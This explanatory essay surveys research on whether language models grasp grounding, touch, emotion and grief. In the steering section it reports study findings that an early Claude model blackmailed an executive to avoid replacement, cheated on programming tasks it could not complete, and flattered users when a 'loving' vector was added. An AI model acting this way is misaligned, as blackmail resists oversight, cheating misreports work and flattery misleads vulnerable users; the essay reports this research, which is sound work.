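A language model has processed the word "embrace" many times, near words like "warm", "arms" and "goodbye", but has never been held. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether words can mean anything to such a system. Their dispute is about grounding, which means connecting words to what they stand for through perception or action rather than only through other words.

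In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Every definition leads to more definitions, so the learner never reaches anything a word stands for. Harnad thought some words had to connect to the world through the senses before other words could get their meaning from them.

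Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models in 2020. They imagined a very intelligent octopus that taps an undersea cable through which two people, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages. The octopus learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually starts answering in place of one of them. This works for small talk. Then the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to fight it off with some sticks. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, so it can't suggest anything useful. Bender and Koller concluded that a system can't learn meaning from the form of language alone. Today's chatbots can give sensible advice about bears, but that doesn't settle whether Bender and Koller were right, because people have written a lot about bears.

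The opposing view is that text carries much of the structure of the world because the people who write it experience that world. They often describe fur and wool as "soft" but seldom gravel, and a model has to learn this pattern to predict their sentences. People blind from birth reason well about colour, which gives this view some support. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) cites the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, who argue that models trained only on text can acquire meanings that extend beyond language.

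Ma and Narayanan argue that intelligence needs grounding but doesn't need a body. They count an agent as intelligent if it has goals, predicts what will happen, understands cause and effect, and learns from experience. They think prediction needs no grounding, since chatbots predict language very well without it. The other three abilities need surroundings that respond consistently to what the agent does, but those surroundings could be digital. Their example is an agent that sells code and other services online and uses its earnings to learn which kinds of work to do more of.

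This argument helps only a little with grief. Ma and Narayanan treat emotion and consciousness as specific to human intelligence, and say that a digital agent doesn't need physical intuition. Their agent might learn what a sale is by making one, but if a customer mentioned an embrace, it might have only other people's descriptions to rely on. Some of a system's words may therefore connect to the world better than others, which is a reason to test a few thousand at a time.

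### Rating words for touch and movement

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) did this with two existing collections of human ratings. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated 5,553 English words on scales such as how pleasant, exciting and easy to picture each one is. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience what a word stands for through touch, hearing, smell, taste, sight and sensations inside the body, and by moving the legs, arms, mouth, head and torso. The two collections share 4,442 words.

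Xu and colleagues gave four models the same instructions and word lists, and ran each model four times. When they asked a model how much it experienced a word through the senses, it replied that it had no biological body, so they asked how much "human beings" experience the word that way. The test therefore measures explanatory understanding, because the model reports what is typical of people.

The researchers first checked whether the model and people ranked the words in the same order. Suppose the model and people gave these invented ratings on a scale from 0 to 5.

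| Word | Touch, people | Touch, model | Torso, people | Torso, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| embrace | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 1 |
| blanket | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| alarm | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The usual formula for a rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of words and d is the difference between a word's two ranks. The imaginary model's touch ratings are all too low, but they put the three words in the same order as people's ratings do, so the correlation is 1. Its torso ratings put "blanket" above "embrace", the reverse of people's order, which lowers the correlation to 1 − 12/24, or 0.5. The model's ratings reflect that people feel an embrace on the skin, but underrate how much it involves the torso.

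Xu and colleagues also analyzed several ratings together by treating each word as a point, with its ratings as coordinates. Words with similar ratings lie close together, so "embrace" should be near "cuddle" and far from "alarm". They then compared the distances between words in each model's ratings with the distances in each person's.

The models' ratings were closest to people's on the scales that don't involve the senses or movement. GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.93 for pleasantness, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for movements of the hand and arm. When Xu and colleagues compared distances between words, the two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, scored only about 0.02 lower on the senses than on the non-sensory scales, but about 0.21 lower on movement. The two Google models, PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, did much worse on both the senses and movement, with no reliable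 difference between the two. The decline from non-sensory scales to the senses to movement is therefore less even than in the overall result.

GPT-4 did surprisingly well on touch. In Xu and colleagues' study, its touch ratings agreed with individual people's ratings at least as well as those people's ratings agreed with one another. GPT-4 also met this benchmark for sight, taste, internal sensations, and movements of the arm and head, but it fell short on smell, hearing, and movements of the leg, mouth and torso. The other three models fell short on every sense and every kind of movement. The benchmark isn't very demanding, because individual people's ratings are idiosyncratic, and a model that always gives the typical answer will agree with most of them fairly well. Still, GPT-4's result makes it hard to maintain that a model learns almost nothing about touch from text. The example of the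 widower's coat fits GPT-4's weakness on smell better than its performance on touch.

Xu and colleagues suggest that movement may be harder because people describe their movements less often than what they see or feel, or because ideas about movement depend more on having a body. The first explanation fits habits such as finding a light switch in the dark, which people rarely mention. If it is correct, a model might improve by reading more descriptions of how people move, without moving itself.

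The main tests ran in May and June 2023 on the OpenAI models, and a later check on DeepSeek-V3 gave results similar to GPT-4's. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) compared 21 models, including newer systems such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with people's ratings of 751 nouns on 14 scales. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, with an average correlation of 0.76. Because groups of people also differ from each other, the most a model could be expected to reach is 0.89 by one of the paper's estimates and 0.78 by another. The best models are therefore either fairly close to people or level with them, depending on the estimate.

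Model size made a large difference on the sensory scales. The smallest Llama model in the study correlated with human ratings at −0.16, the largest at 0.73, and Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.87. Movement remained a weakness, with correlations of 0.39 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the much smaller Gemma 3 12B reached 0.69. But the study had only one movement scale, which measured how much people associate a word with their own movement, so it is weaker evidence about movement than the Lancaster ratings. Neither study covers the newer models released since.

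Xu and colleagues also note that models reach these scores after taking in far more text than anyone encounters in a lifetime. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) reports that children's word learning speeds up as they go along, while that of models doesn't. A child learning the word "hug" is usually hugged at the same time, but a difference in speed can't show that the hug is the cause.

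### Whether pictures help

If the problem is a lack of sensation, adding one sense should help, and Xu and colleagues found some evidence that it does. They compared GPT-4 and Gemini, which learned from images as well as text, with GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, which learned from text alone. The newer model in each pair improved most on the scales most closely related to sight. How closely a scale was related to sight accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement for the OpenAI pair and 26% for the Google pair. Touch was one of the scales that improved, perhaps because people can often see that something is soft.

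But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in much more than its exposure to images, and the companies haven't published enough about the training to separate the causes. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) tested models with and without training on images on more than 1,700 questions about perception, and found no significant advantage for those trained on images. The ratings collected by Chlapanis and colleagues cover two Alibaba models with the same number of parameters. On the sensory scales, the ratings from Qwen3 8B, which handles only text, correlated with people's at 0.81, while those from Qwen3-VL 8B, which also takes images, correlated at 0.30. Training on images evidently doesn't guarantee better knowledge of how things feel, and what else a model learns, and how well, may matter more.

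### What models mention without being asked

A rating scale gives a model a strong hint, because asking how much people experience an embrace through touch suggests that touch might matter. Chlapanis and colleagues therefore also repeated two experiments in which people had listed what came to mind for a word.

In an invented example, a person lists "arms", "warmth", "relief" and "my grandmother" for "embrace", while a model lists "hug", "affection", "acceptance" and "greeting". In the first experiment, a coder sorts each item into one of four categories: the senses and movement, emotions and other internal states, social life, or association with other words. Half of the person's list concerns the senses and movement, and none of the model's does. The researchers calculate the share of items in each category for every word, then check whether the same words have large shares in a category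 for both models and people. Even if a model rated "embrace" 5 out of 5 for touch, it could still produce the second list.

In the first experiment, which used 293 abstract nouns, no model's lists had an average correlation above about 0.37 with people's lists. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.26 and GPT-5.4 reached 0.30. Chlapanis and colleagues estimate that the lists of two large groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. Results were similar in the second experiment, which used 236 abstract words and different categories. The best model reached about 0.36, and the corresponding estimate for people was 0.91. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

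The ceiling compares the averages of whole groups, in which individual quirks cancel out. A single person's four items per word would match the average much less closely, so the gap between a model and one person would look smaller. But noise doesn't fully explain the gap, because the models' lists resembled one another far more than they resembled people's. Overall, models mentioned the senses and movement about as often as people did, though for different words, so a shortage of touch wasn't the main difference. The models relied more on association with other words and mentioned emotions and other internal states less.

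These results are for abstract words, such as "justice" and "theory". On 119 concrete words, the models' correlations were between 0.29 and 0.53. "Coat" is concrete and "comfort" is abstract, so a model might list roughly what people would for the coat but do worse on the comfort the widower gets from it.

The models seem to represent some of the material missing from their lists. Chlapanis and colleagues searched the internal activity of two small models, Gemma 3 4B and 12B, for patterns that rise and fall with human ratings, and found them for the senses, movement and emotion. When they strengthened a sensory pattern in the 4B model, the share of sensory and movement items in its lists rose by about five percentage points.

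Stories offer a more natural test than lists. In *The Zero Body Problem*, Hicke, Hamilton and Mimno (2025) took 1,000 writing prompts from the forum Reddit, each with a story by a person, and had 19 models write a story for each prompt. The most recent models were from the Gemini 2.0 and Llama 3.3 generations. They looked up every word of each story in the Lancaster ratings and in a list of concreteness ratings, gave rarer words more weight, and calculated how strongly the story drew on each sense and part of the body.

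Every model differed from the human writers on at least ten of the twelve measures, but not always in the same direction. Llama, OLMo, Phi and Qwen models mostly used less sensory language than people. Gemini models used more, as in the opening "The chipped ceramic mug warmed my hands". The differences were small, and nobody would conclude from them that Gemini models understand touch better than people do. The amount of sensory language in a text is therefore a poor guide to how well its author understands sensation. A condolence message full of warm hands and empty chairs may only reflect which model family produced it.

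Hicke and colleagues suspected that training on human preferences had changed how models write. They examined Anthropic's public collection of paired replies, in which people had marked the one they preferred. The rejected replies contained slightly more language about touch, sight and arm movement, while the preferred ones contained more about sensations inside the body. Most of the models that used little sensory language used the least of the kinds that were most common in the rejected replies. However, the Gemini models showed the reverse pattern, the evidence is only a correlation, and many of the companies don't say what they trained on. If the suspicion is right, some chatbots leave touch out of their replies because people rewarded them for other things, and a developer could change that without giving the model new knowledge of touch.

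### Training models on touch

Developers can also train a model directly on people's ratings. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* They trained it to match human ratings of about 2,400 English words, then tested it on English and Dutch words. The correlation between its touch ratings and people's rose from 0.32 to 0.83. A version trained on Dutch ratings reached 0.77 on English words, so the training had taught it more than the scores of individual words.

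The model still had no skin, and it learned to rate touch from people's numerical ratings. A high score on this kind of test therefore can't be evidence of experiential knowledge, and a low score is weak evidence against it, since a person with an unusual sense of touch might also disagree with the average. Taste improved less, from 0.36 to 0.56. Wu and colleagues think this is because people rate most words near zero for taste and smell, which leaves the model little to learn from. Someone teaching a model about the smell of a coat would face the same difficulty.

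What the model learned also depended on the format of its training data. Wu and colleagues trained another version on the same kind of information in question-and-answer form. When asked for ratings, this version reached only 0.53 on touch and did no better than the untrained model on five of the eleven scales. They didn't test whether training on ratings improves conversation, but this result is a reason to doubt that learning to rate "embrace" accurately would automatically improve how a model talks to a widow.

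All these tests use words chosen in advance. *TouchAI* (Zhong, Gatti and colleagues, 2024) started from real fabrics instead. Forty people put their hands into a box that hid two pieces of cloth and described aloud how one felt compared with the other. The system was given the identity of one cloth, the reference, and had to identify the other, the target, from 20 possibilities. It used an OpenAI model, text-embedding-3-small, which turns text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers had already turned a written description of each fabric into numbers. The system added the numbers for what the person said to those for the reference cloth, and picked the fabric whose numbers were closest to the result. If it was wrong, the person compared the target with the wrongly picked fabric, and the system tried again, up to five times.

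The model identified the right fabric in 18 of 80 rounds (22.5%), slightly below the 23.7% expected from random guessing. It identified silk satin all four times it came up but did badly with cotton denim. People rated how similar its wrong guesses felt to the real fabric, giving an average of 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 10.

The failure may be due more to the method than to what language models know about cloth. The fabric descriptions came largely from trade books and covered fibres, production and common uses as well as feel. Adding up numbers may also be a poor way to capture a comparison such as "a bit rougher and lighter than this one". A chatbot could reason about the comparison in steps, but Zhong and colleagues, who ran the study in February and March 2024, didn't test one on this task. The study does show that a system can group texts sensibly by meaning and still be unable to identify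 the fabric a person is holding from her description.

A few researchers are training models on data from touch sensors. Zhong and colleagues describe a dataset called Touch-Vision-Language, which pairs sensor readings with photographs and with labels such as "coarse, woven, deformable". A model trained on it matched touch readings to the right image 79.5% of the time, but to the right words only 36.7% of the time. People wrote about a tenth of the labels, and a model with no sense of touch generated the rest.

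Better labels would not bring such a model much closer to what a mourner misses. The sensor records what a surface is like when the machine presses on it, but a widow misses being touched by her husband.

### What the gap means for a mourner

These tests measure how far a word involves touch for people in general. Touch matters to a mourner mostly because of a particular relationship, which none of the tests covers. A model might underrate the torso's part in an embrace and still work out that a woman nobody has hugged since the funeral may want a hug more than advice, because people have often written about that. A model whose ratings matched people's exactly might not understand why a widower has kept his wife's side of the bed made up. The measured gap in words for touch and movement therefore gives no direct reason to think that a model can't understand what it means to lose someone's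 touch.

The free lists are more worrying than the ratings, because mourners seldom ask their listeners to rate anything. The widower might tell a chatbot that the evenings are the worst part. A friend might think of the couple on the sofa with her feet in his lap, and ask whether he misses having her next to him. A chatbot that relies on associations between words might talk about loneliness and suggest an evening class. If he asked whether people miss being touched after a death, it would say yes and explain why. Like the chatbot that puts the coat in the charity pile, it would have failed to use what it knew. Grasp of significance includes bringing up what matters unprompted. However, listing four associations for "justice" is very different from talking with a widower, and a model that has read his previous messages has far more to go on than a single word.

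Movement may cause a different problem, because people don't mention many of the bodily habits of a shared life, such as stepping aside in a narrow kitchen or reaching out an arm in bed at night. A good interviewer would ask the widower to describe an ordinary evening from the moment he comes in the door, and a chatbot can ask that too.

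## How well language models recognise and represent emotion

Researchers can give language models the same tests that psychologists use to measure how well people recognise emotions. *Heartificial Intelligence* reports how eleven models did on four tests of empathy between June and November 2024. In the Situational Test of Emotional Understanding, each question describes a situation, and the test-taker chooses the emotion the person in it would most likely feel. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, chose the right answer 80% of the time, compared with an average of 71% for a group of 118 psychology students at the University of Sydney.

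The three strongest models did less evenly on the other tests. The human scores come from earlier studies of students.

| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion in a described situation | 80% | 73% | 71% | 71% |
| Sadness in photographs of eyes | 100% | 25% | 75% | 69% |
| Fear in photographs of eyes | 50% | 44% | 56% | 67% |
| Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, out of 64 | 14 | 12.5 | 12 | about 44.5 |

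The test of described situations is evidence of explanatory understanding, but only of a general kind. It doesn't measure empathic accuracy, because its correct answers come from a manual rather than from people who were in the situations. For example, a man whose wife died after a long illness may feel mostly relief for a while. If the manual's answer is "sadness", a model that answers "sadness" is marked correct even though it is wrong about him.

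In another of the tests, the Strange Stories, the test-taker explains why a character said something untrue, such as a white lie. The same three models got perfect scores, but the comparison groups were children, and the best-scoring group was eight years old. The models found the photographs harder. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised sadness in only two of the eight photographs of sadness. Newer models may read faces better, and the weakness matters little in a typed conversation.

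The Toronto Empathy Questionnaire is meant to measure shared feeling. People rate how often they are moved by others or indifferent to them. The researchers prompted each model to answer as if it were evaluating its own emotional experiences. The models scored low, and five of the eleven got exactly 0. Half of the sixteen statements describe a lack of empathy, and the standard scoring reverses those, so a respondent who answered "never" to everything would get 32. To get 0, a model would have to claim that it never feels for anyone and is always indifferent. It seems more likely that the scores are low because the researchers counted refusals as zeros or added up the ratings without reversing any.

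A model's answers about its own feelings depend on how its developers trained it to describe itself. *Heartificial Intelligence* notes that psychologists doubt whether self-report questionnaires measure shared feeling even in people.

### Advice three weeks after a death

A model that knows what people usually feel after a death may still give a bereaved person poor advice. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) examined the advice of 41 models from eight developers, including recent models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They wrote 19 short cases, mostly about people with a mental health condition. They also included someone who was grieving normally three weeks after their spouse's death, as a case in which the person probably needed no treatment.

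Flathers and colleagues wrote each case in three versions: a clinician describing a patient, a relative describing a loved one, and the person describing themselves. They followed each case with either an open question about what the model would recommend or a yes-or-no question about one type of help, such as therapy or apps. Each model answered every combination three times. Another language model then picked out the recommendations. On whether a reply advised against something, it agreed with human coders about as well as they agreed with each other.

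Complicated grief therapy is for people with what clinicians now call prolonged grief disorder, whose grief stays intense and disabling long after the death. Three weeks is far too soon to tell whether someone will need it. Flathers and colleagues found that models recommended it in 6% of replies to the open question, and in 27% of replies to the open question and the therapy question combined. Nearly half of the replies to the therapy question must therefore have recommended it.

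The models seldom mistook three weeks of grief for a disorder. Of the 738 replies, 246 mentioned the treatment, but 211 of those either said it wasn't needed now or suggested it only if the grief persisted. The remaining 35 were under 5% of all replies, and some of them may have contained a condition that the keyword search missed.

More often, in 54% of replies, the models recommended supportive psychotherapy, a gentler kind in which a therapist mainly listens and helps the person cope. Flathers and colleagues also asked 29 of the models to rate treatments from −3 to +3 for each case. For the bereaved person, supportive therapy averaged +2.8 and no therapy +1.8. In reply to the open question, models named an average of 5.0 forms of help for this person, compared with 1.6 for a case of everyday stress and 11.8 across all the cases. These could include books, helplines and support organisations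 as well as treatments.

When asked about apps, models recommended the meditation app Calm to the bereaved person in 84% of replies, compared with only about 1% of replies to the open question. Someone who asks for an app at three in the morning will probably get the name of one, though a friend might ask why they are awake.

The audit offers encouraging but limited evidence that the models grasp the significance of a loss. Knowing that grief at three weeks is normal helps an adviser avoid one serious mistake, but it doesn't help them weigh a particular loss. The audit also gave each model only one short case, with no chance to ask questions. Whether supportive therapy is sensible depends on facts about the man, such as whether his daughter visits every evening or he has spoken to nobody since the funeral. Flathers and colleagues could add such facts to the same case and check whether the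 recommendations change.

They could also vary the culture, since all their questions were in American English and mentioned no country. A widow in Japan might say that she talks to her husband every morning at the household altar. A model with a grasp of significance wouldn't treat this as a reason to recommend therapy.

### Finding emotions inside a model

A model could produce a good reply from a stock phrase, so researchers also study its internal activity as it processes text. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic looked for emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5. These are directions in the model's internal activity that each correspond to one emotion concept.

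1. They listed 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 very short stories for each, twelve on each of 100 topics. The instructions banned the emotion word and its synonyms, so a story had to convey the emotion through what characters did, said, thought and felt in their bodies.
2. They ran the stories through the model and recorded its activity, which is a long list of numbers for each piece of text. They averaged these lists over all the stories for one emotion, ignoring the opening of each story, where the emotion might not yet be apparent.
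3. From each emotion's average they subtracted the average over all the emotions, which left what was distinctive about that emotion.
4. They removed patterns that were also prominent when the model read unemotional dialogues.

As an invented example, suppose the activity consisted of two numbers and there were only three emotions. The averages are (5, 2) for "grief-stricken", (4, 2) for "sad" and (0, 5) for "joyful". Subtracting the overall average, (3, 3), gives vectors of (2, −1), (1, −1) and (−3, 2). Researchers compare two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine is 0.95 for "grief-stricken" and "sad", and −0.99 for "grief-stricken" and "joyful".

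The real vectors for grief and sadness also pointed in similar directions, and when Sofroniew and colleagues sorted the 171 vectors into ten groups, both fell into the same group as melancholy. The direction along which the vectors differed most separated pleasant from unpleasant emotions, and the second separated intense emotions from quiet ones such as nostalgia. Psychologists call these dimensions valence and arousal. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, position on the first direction correlated with human ratings of valence at 0.81, and position on the second correlated with ratings of arousal at 0.66.

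Sofroniew and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this map. They expect that a much simpler program, which only turns words or texts into numbers according to their meaning, might produce a similar map from the stories or even from the emotion words alone. A system could therefore place grief next to sadness because writers use the two words in similar ways. The map is evidence that the model has learned how emotion concepts relate to one another, which is a modest part of explanatory understanding.

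The study also covers grief only coarsely. Its 171 emotion words include "grief-stricken", "heartbroken", "lonely" and "nostalgic", but not "yearning", "longing" or "homesick", so the study can't show whether Claude distinguishes yearning from sadness. The model wrote twelve stories about a grief-stricken character for each topic, but most topics weren't about death. They included a cancelled surprise party and a neighbour who wants to put up a fence. The resulting vector captures what Claude writes when told that someone is grief-stricken, which may differ from how bereaved people behave.

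Researchers can also check a model's map of emotion against human brain activity. In *Bridging the behavior-neural gap*, Du, Lu and colleagues (2025) used 2,180 emotional videos and brain scans of five people who had watched them. Qwen2-VL, a model that accepts video, repeatedly picked the odd one out of three videos. Llama 3.1, a text-only model, did the same with written descriptions. Du and colleagues used millions of these choices to build a map for each model, placing videos close together if the model tended to group them. They then checked whether videos close together on the map had also produced similar brain activity.

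The video model's map matched the brain scans better than the text-only model's did, and better than maps based on people's own ratings of the videos. Du and colleagues conclude that learning from images helps a model represent emotion as the brain does. But the video model received the videos that the people in the scanner had watched, while the text-only model received only descriptions, which leave out a great deal. The video model's advantage may come from having more information about each video rather than from a better representation of emotion. The text-only map was slightly better at separating the videos by the kind of emotion people had assigned to them.

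### What the emotion vectors respond to

Sofroniew and colleagues next wrote twelve messages that each suggested an emotion without naming it. In the message for sadness, a user said their dog had died that morning after fourteen years together, and they didn't know what to do with his things. The researchers measured Claude's internal activity just before it began its reply. This activity generally matched the vector for the intended emotion, and messages about loss or threat raised the "sad" and "afraid" vectors. The "loving" vector was active for all twelve messages, which the researchers think reflects Claude's tendency to respond with empathy.

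The model had therefore connected a dead dog's belongings with sadness, although the user never mentioned feeling sad. It is less clear whose sadness the activity represented. In a separate test, Sofroniew and colleagues used messages that called for a reply in a different mood, such as a user cheerfully dismissing chest pains. Activity just before the reply had a correlation of 0.87 with the reply's emotional tone, compared with 0.59 for activity at the end of the user's message. The "sad" activity after the message about the dog may partly reflect the tone of the condolence that Claude was about to write.

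Another experiment comes closer to showing that a model can grasp what a fact means for a person. A user says they feel great because a dose of the painkiller Tylenol has taken away all their pain, and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, which is dangerous, and left the rest of the message unchanged, the "terrified" vector became more active, even though the user seemed unaware of the danger.

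People who write about overdoses say they are dangerous, however, whereas most losses matter because of one person's history. Researchers could test whether a model takes that history into account by using the earlier example of the neighbour who cuts back the roses. In one version, the widower has mentioned that his wife planted them the year they moved in, and in the other, they came with the house. The researchers would then compare how active the model's "grief-stricken" representation becomes when he reports the pruning. Sofroniew and colleagues did something similar with a couple's anniversary party. When the user had first written that the marriage was going badly, the "happy" representation was less active through the description of the party, although the description was the same.

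A listener also has to keep track of who feels what. Suppose someone writes that a widower is heartbroken about selling his house but his son is relieved, then mentions each of them again. In 16 texts of this kind, the vector for a person's emotion became active again when the text returned to that person, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. Language models can do this because a mechanism called attention lets them draw on their processing of earlier text when they reach a new word.

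Sofroniew and colleagues found that, in dialogues, one set of vectors represents the current speaker's emotions and another, pointing in very different directions, represents the other speaker's. Both sets also worked for two invented characters, so neither was specific to the user or to Claude. The researchers found no vectors reserved for Claude's own emotions.

When a friend is sad for a widower, she feels her own sadness as well as knowing about his. In Claude, the "sad" vector can be active because the user is grieving, because a character in a novel is, or because Claude is writing a sympathetic reply, so its activity can't show that Claude shares anyone's sadness. Training Claude as an assistant also increased "brooding", "gloomy" and "sad" activity before its replies and reduced "playful" and "enthusiastic" activity. A sombre reply to a mourner may partly result from that training.

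### Turning an emotion up or down

From this evidence alone, the vectors might register emotion without affecting what Claude does. To test this, Sofroniew and colleagues used a method called steering, in which they added a vector to the model's activity while it was working, or subtracted it.

The most striking results did not involve grief. In one test, Claude plays an assistant at a company that plans to replace it, and it discovers that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and subtracting it lowered it to 0%. In another test, the researchers gave Claude programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. It cheated in about 70% of runs when they steered it strongly towards "desperate", and in about 5% when they steered it equally strongly away. In one case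 of cheating, Claude's text showed no sign of desperation.

The "loving" vector is more relevant to mourners. Adding it made Claude more likely to tell people what they wanted to hear, and subtracting it made Claude harsher. One user believed that their paintings predicted disasters. Claude normally suggested that the user was noticing coincidences, but with the vector added it called the paintings a gift. A model can therefore be warm and still show poor judgement, as a friend can.

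In another conversation, where Claude was not steered, a user said that their late grandfather communicated with them by flickering the lights and controlling the television. Claude replied that the user seemed to be finding comfort in a meaningful pattern, then gently explained that human brains are very good at finding patterns. The "loving" vector was most active in the first part of the reply, which Sofroniew and colleagues describe as sycophantic, meaning it flatters the user or goes along with what they say.

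Rees's study of widows and widowers found that sensing a dead spouse's presence is common. Someone who says that the lights flickered may want to talk about their grandfather, not find out what caused the flickering. Whether Claude should disagree depends on whether the belief comforts or frightens the user, and on whether they are about to act on it. An adviser would need to ask the user about this, and turning the "loving" vector up or down can't provide the answer.

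### Whether these are emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning that representations of emotion concepts lead it to behave somewhat as a person with those emotions would. They say explicitly that this doesn't imply that Claude feels anything. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) object that even the word "functional" is too strong. They require an AI system to have states that perform two jobs that emotions perform in people, but they don't require it to have a body or conscious feelings.

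One function of emotion is to interpret situations flexibly. The same event may frighten one person and excite another, depending on what each cares about and can control. Goldenberg and Gross accept that Claude partly interprets situations this way. But they point out that brain-imaging studies haven't found a consistent pattern for each emotion, since fear can look quite different across people and occasions. A vector that represents fear the same way every time therefore seems to them more like a learned concept of fear than fear itself.

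This objection is weaker than it appears. Sofroniew and colleagues made each vector by averaging across 1,200 stories, which hides most of the variation between them. The model's activity may differ a good deal from one story about grief to the next. Averaging brain scans in the same way would also produce one pattern per emotion, however much the individual scans varied. The experiments with the painkiller and the party also show that the model's response to the same words depends on the context.

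Emotions also reorganise a person's whole way of dealing with the world. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and makes people want to get away, and these effects last for a while. According to Goldenberg and Gross, Claude's emotion vectors affect its output much as any other feature of the context does. The network's structure is the same for every text it processes, and they see no narrowing of attention, faster decisions or change in motivation.

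The steering experiments count against part of this. Goldenberg and Gross say they would look for changes in attention, in processing speed, and in the type and likelihood of responses. Turning up "desperate" changed how often Claude resorted to blackmail or cheating, which is a change in the last of these. Steering also changed Claude's preferences. Claude chose activities more often when the researchers added "blissful" to their descriptions, and less often when they added "hostile". Goldenberg and Gross could reply that the researchers forced these changes from outside, and that a shift in preferences is not yet a reorganisation of processing.

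Neither side has shown much about attention. Sofroniew and colleagues didn't test whether an emotion vector changes which earlier words the network draws on. It could, even though the network's structure is fixed, because how much the network draws on each earlier word depends on its current activity. A test could use a long letter about a family holiday that mentions a dead brother twice. If strengthening the "grief-stricken" vector made the network draw more heavily on those two mentions, and the effect lasted into later paragraphs about something else, Claude would have something like the narrowed attention that Goldenberg and Gross have in mind.

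The dispute is less important than it looks for the question of what Claude understands, because both sides accept that the model has learned emotion concepts and that these influence what it writes. That supports explanatory understanding, since a listener needs a learned concept of grief to predict what a widower will feel. Neither side claims that the vectors show experiential knowledge or shared feeling. If Goldenberg and Gross are right that a system could have real emotions without conscious feeling, even showing that Claude has emotions would not settle whether it knows what grief is like.

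### A moment's activity and months of grief

Goldenberg and Gross's strongest point is that emotions last. Someone who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. Claude's emotion vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the next few words, so the "sad" vector may be active while Claude writes a condolence and fade when it then explains how to register a death.

Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a more lasting state. They wrote dialogues in which a character had an emotion but hid it or talked about something else, and trained a simple program to identify the emotion from the model's activity. It picked the right emotion out of fifteen between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages it responded to most strongly had little emotion in them. They concluded that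 it had probably learned quirks of the invented dialogues. A lasting state might still exist in a form their methods can't detect. Claude may also not need one, since attention lets it look up what the user said earlier when it becomes relevant.

Human grief isn't constant either. A widow may laugh at a story about her husband during his funeral, and people who cope well take time off from grieving. The difference lies more in what brings the grief back. At five o'clock she hears footsteps and thinks he is home, though nobody has mentioned him, because her habits and attachment bring him to mind. Claude's "grief-stricken" vector becomes active when something in the text makes grief relevant, and once the conversation ends there is no activity until someone writes again.

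Some chatbots save notes between conversations. If a note records that the widower's wife died in March, the chatbot can take her death into account when it replies in September. But a conversation doesn't ordinarily change the numbers the model learned in training. If Millar is right that grieving means slowly changing how one lives without a particular companion, then no such change happens in the model, however often the widower talks to it.

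This needn't make the model's explanations worse. If he tells it that six months have passed, it can take into account how people tend to feel by then. He may notice the difference on his wedding anniversary, when a friend who has been thinking about the date all week calls him, while a chatbot with the date in its notes will usually say nothing until he writes.

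## What bereaved people report about talking to AI

A bereaved person can feel understood by a listener who has understood very little. Suppose the widower tells a chatbot that he can't face clearing the hall, and it replies that letting go takes time and there is no hurry. He may feel understood, although he has never mentioned the coat and the same reply would suit almost anyone. His daughter, however, may know exactly why the coat is still there but speak about it so briskly that he thinks she hasn't noticed. Perceived empathy, or how well understood he feels, is therefore weak evidence of how well either of them understands him.

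### Feeling heard by a machine

In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked people to describe a complex situation they were dealing with, then gave each of them a reply written by either another person or an AI system. The label on the reply didn't always match its real source, so some people read an AI's reply believing that a human had written it. AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI. When the labels were accurate, people felt equally heard by AI and human replies, according to Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*.

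Yin and colleagues also found that the AI detected emotions better than the human writers did. This result concerns how well the AI understood people, in the explanatory sense, while the ratings measure whether people felt understood. ScienceBlog's *AI Interaction* notes that the human writers had no training, so the AI was compared with ordinary strangers, not with counsellors or friends.

Other researchers have asked people to judge replies written to someone else. Ovsyannikova and colleagues found that such readers rated AI's replies as more compassionate than even those of trained crisis responders. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, 43 licensed mental health clinicians rated AI and expert answers to questions from a newspaper advice column, without knowing which were which. On five-point scales, the AI's answers averaged 3.45 for emotional empathy and the experts' 3.05. For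 cognitive empathy, the averages were 3.67 and 3.39, a difference that could be due to chance.

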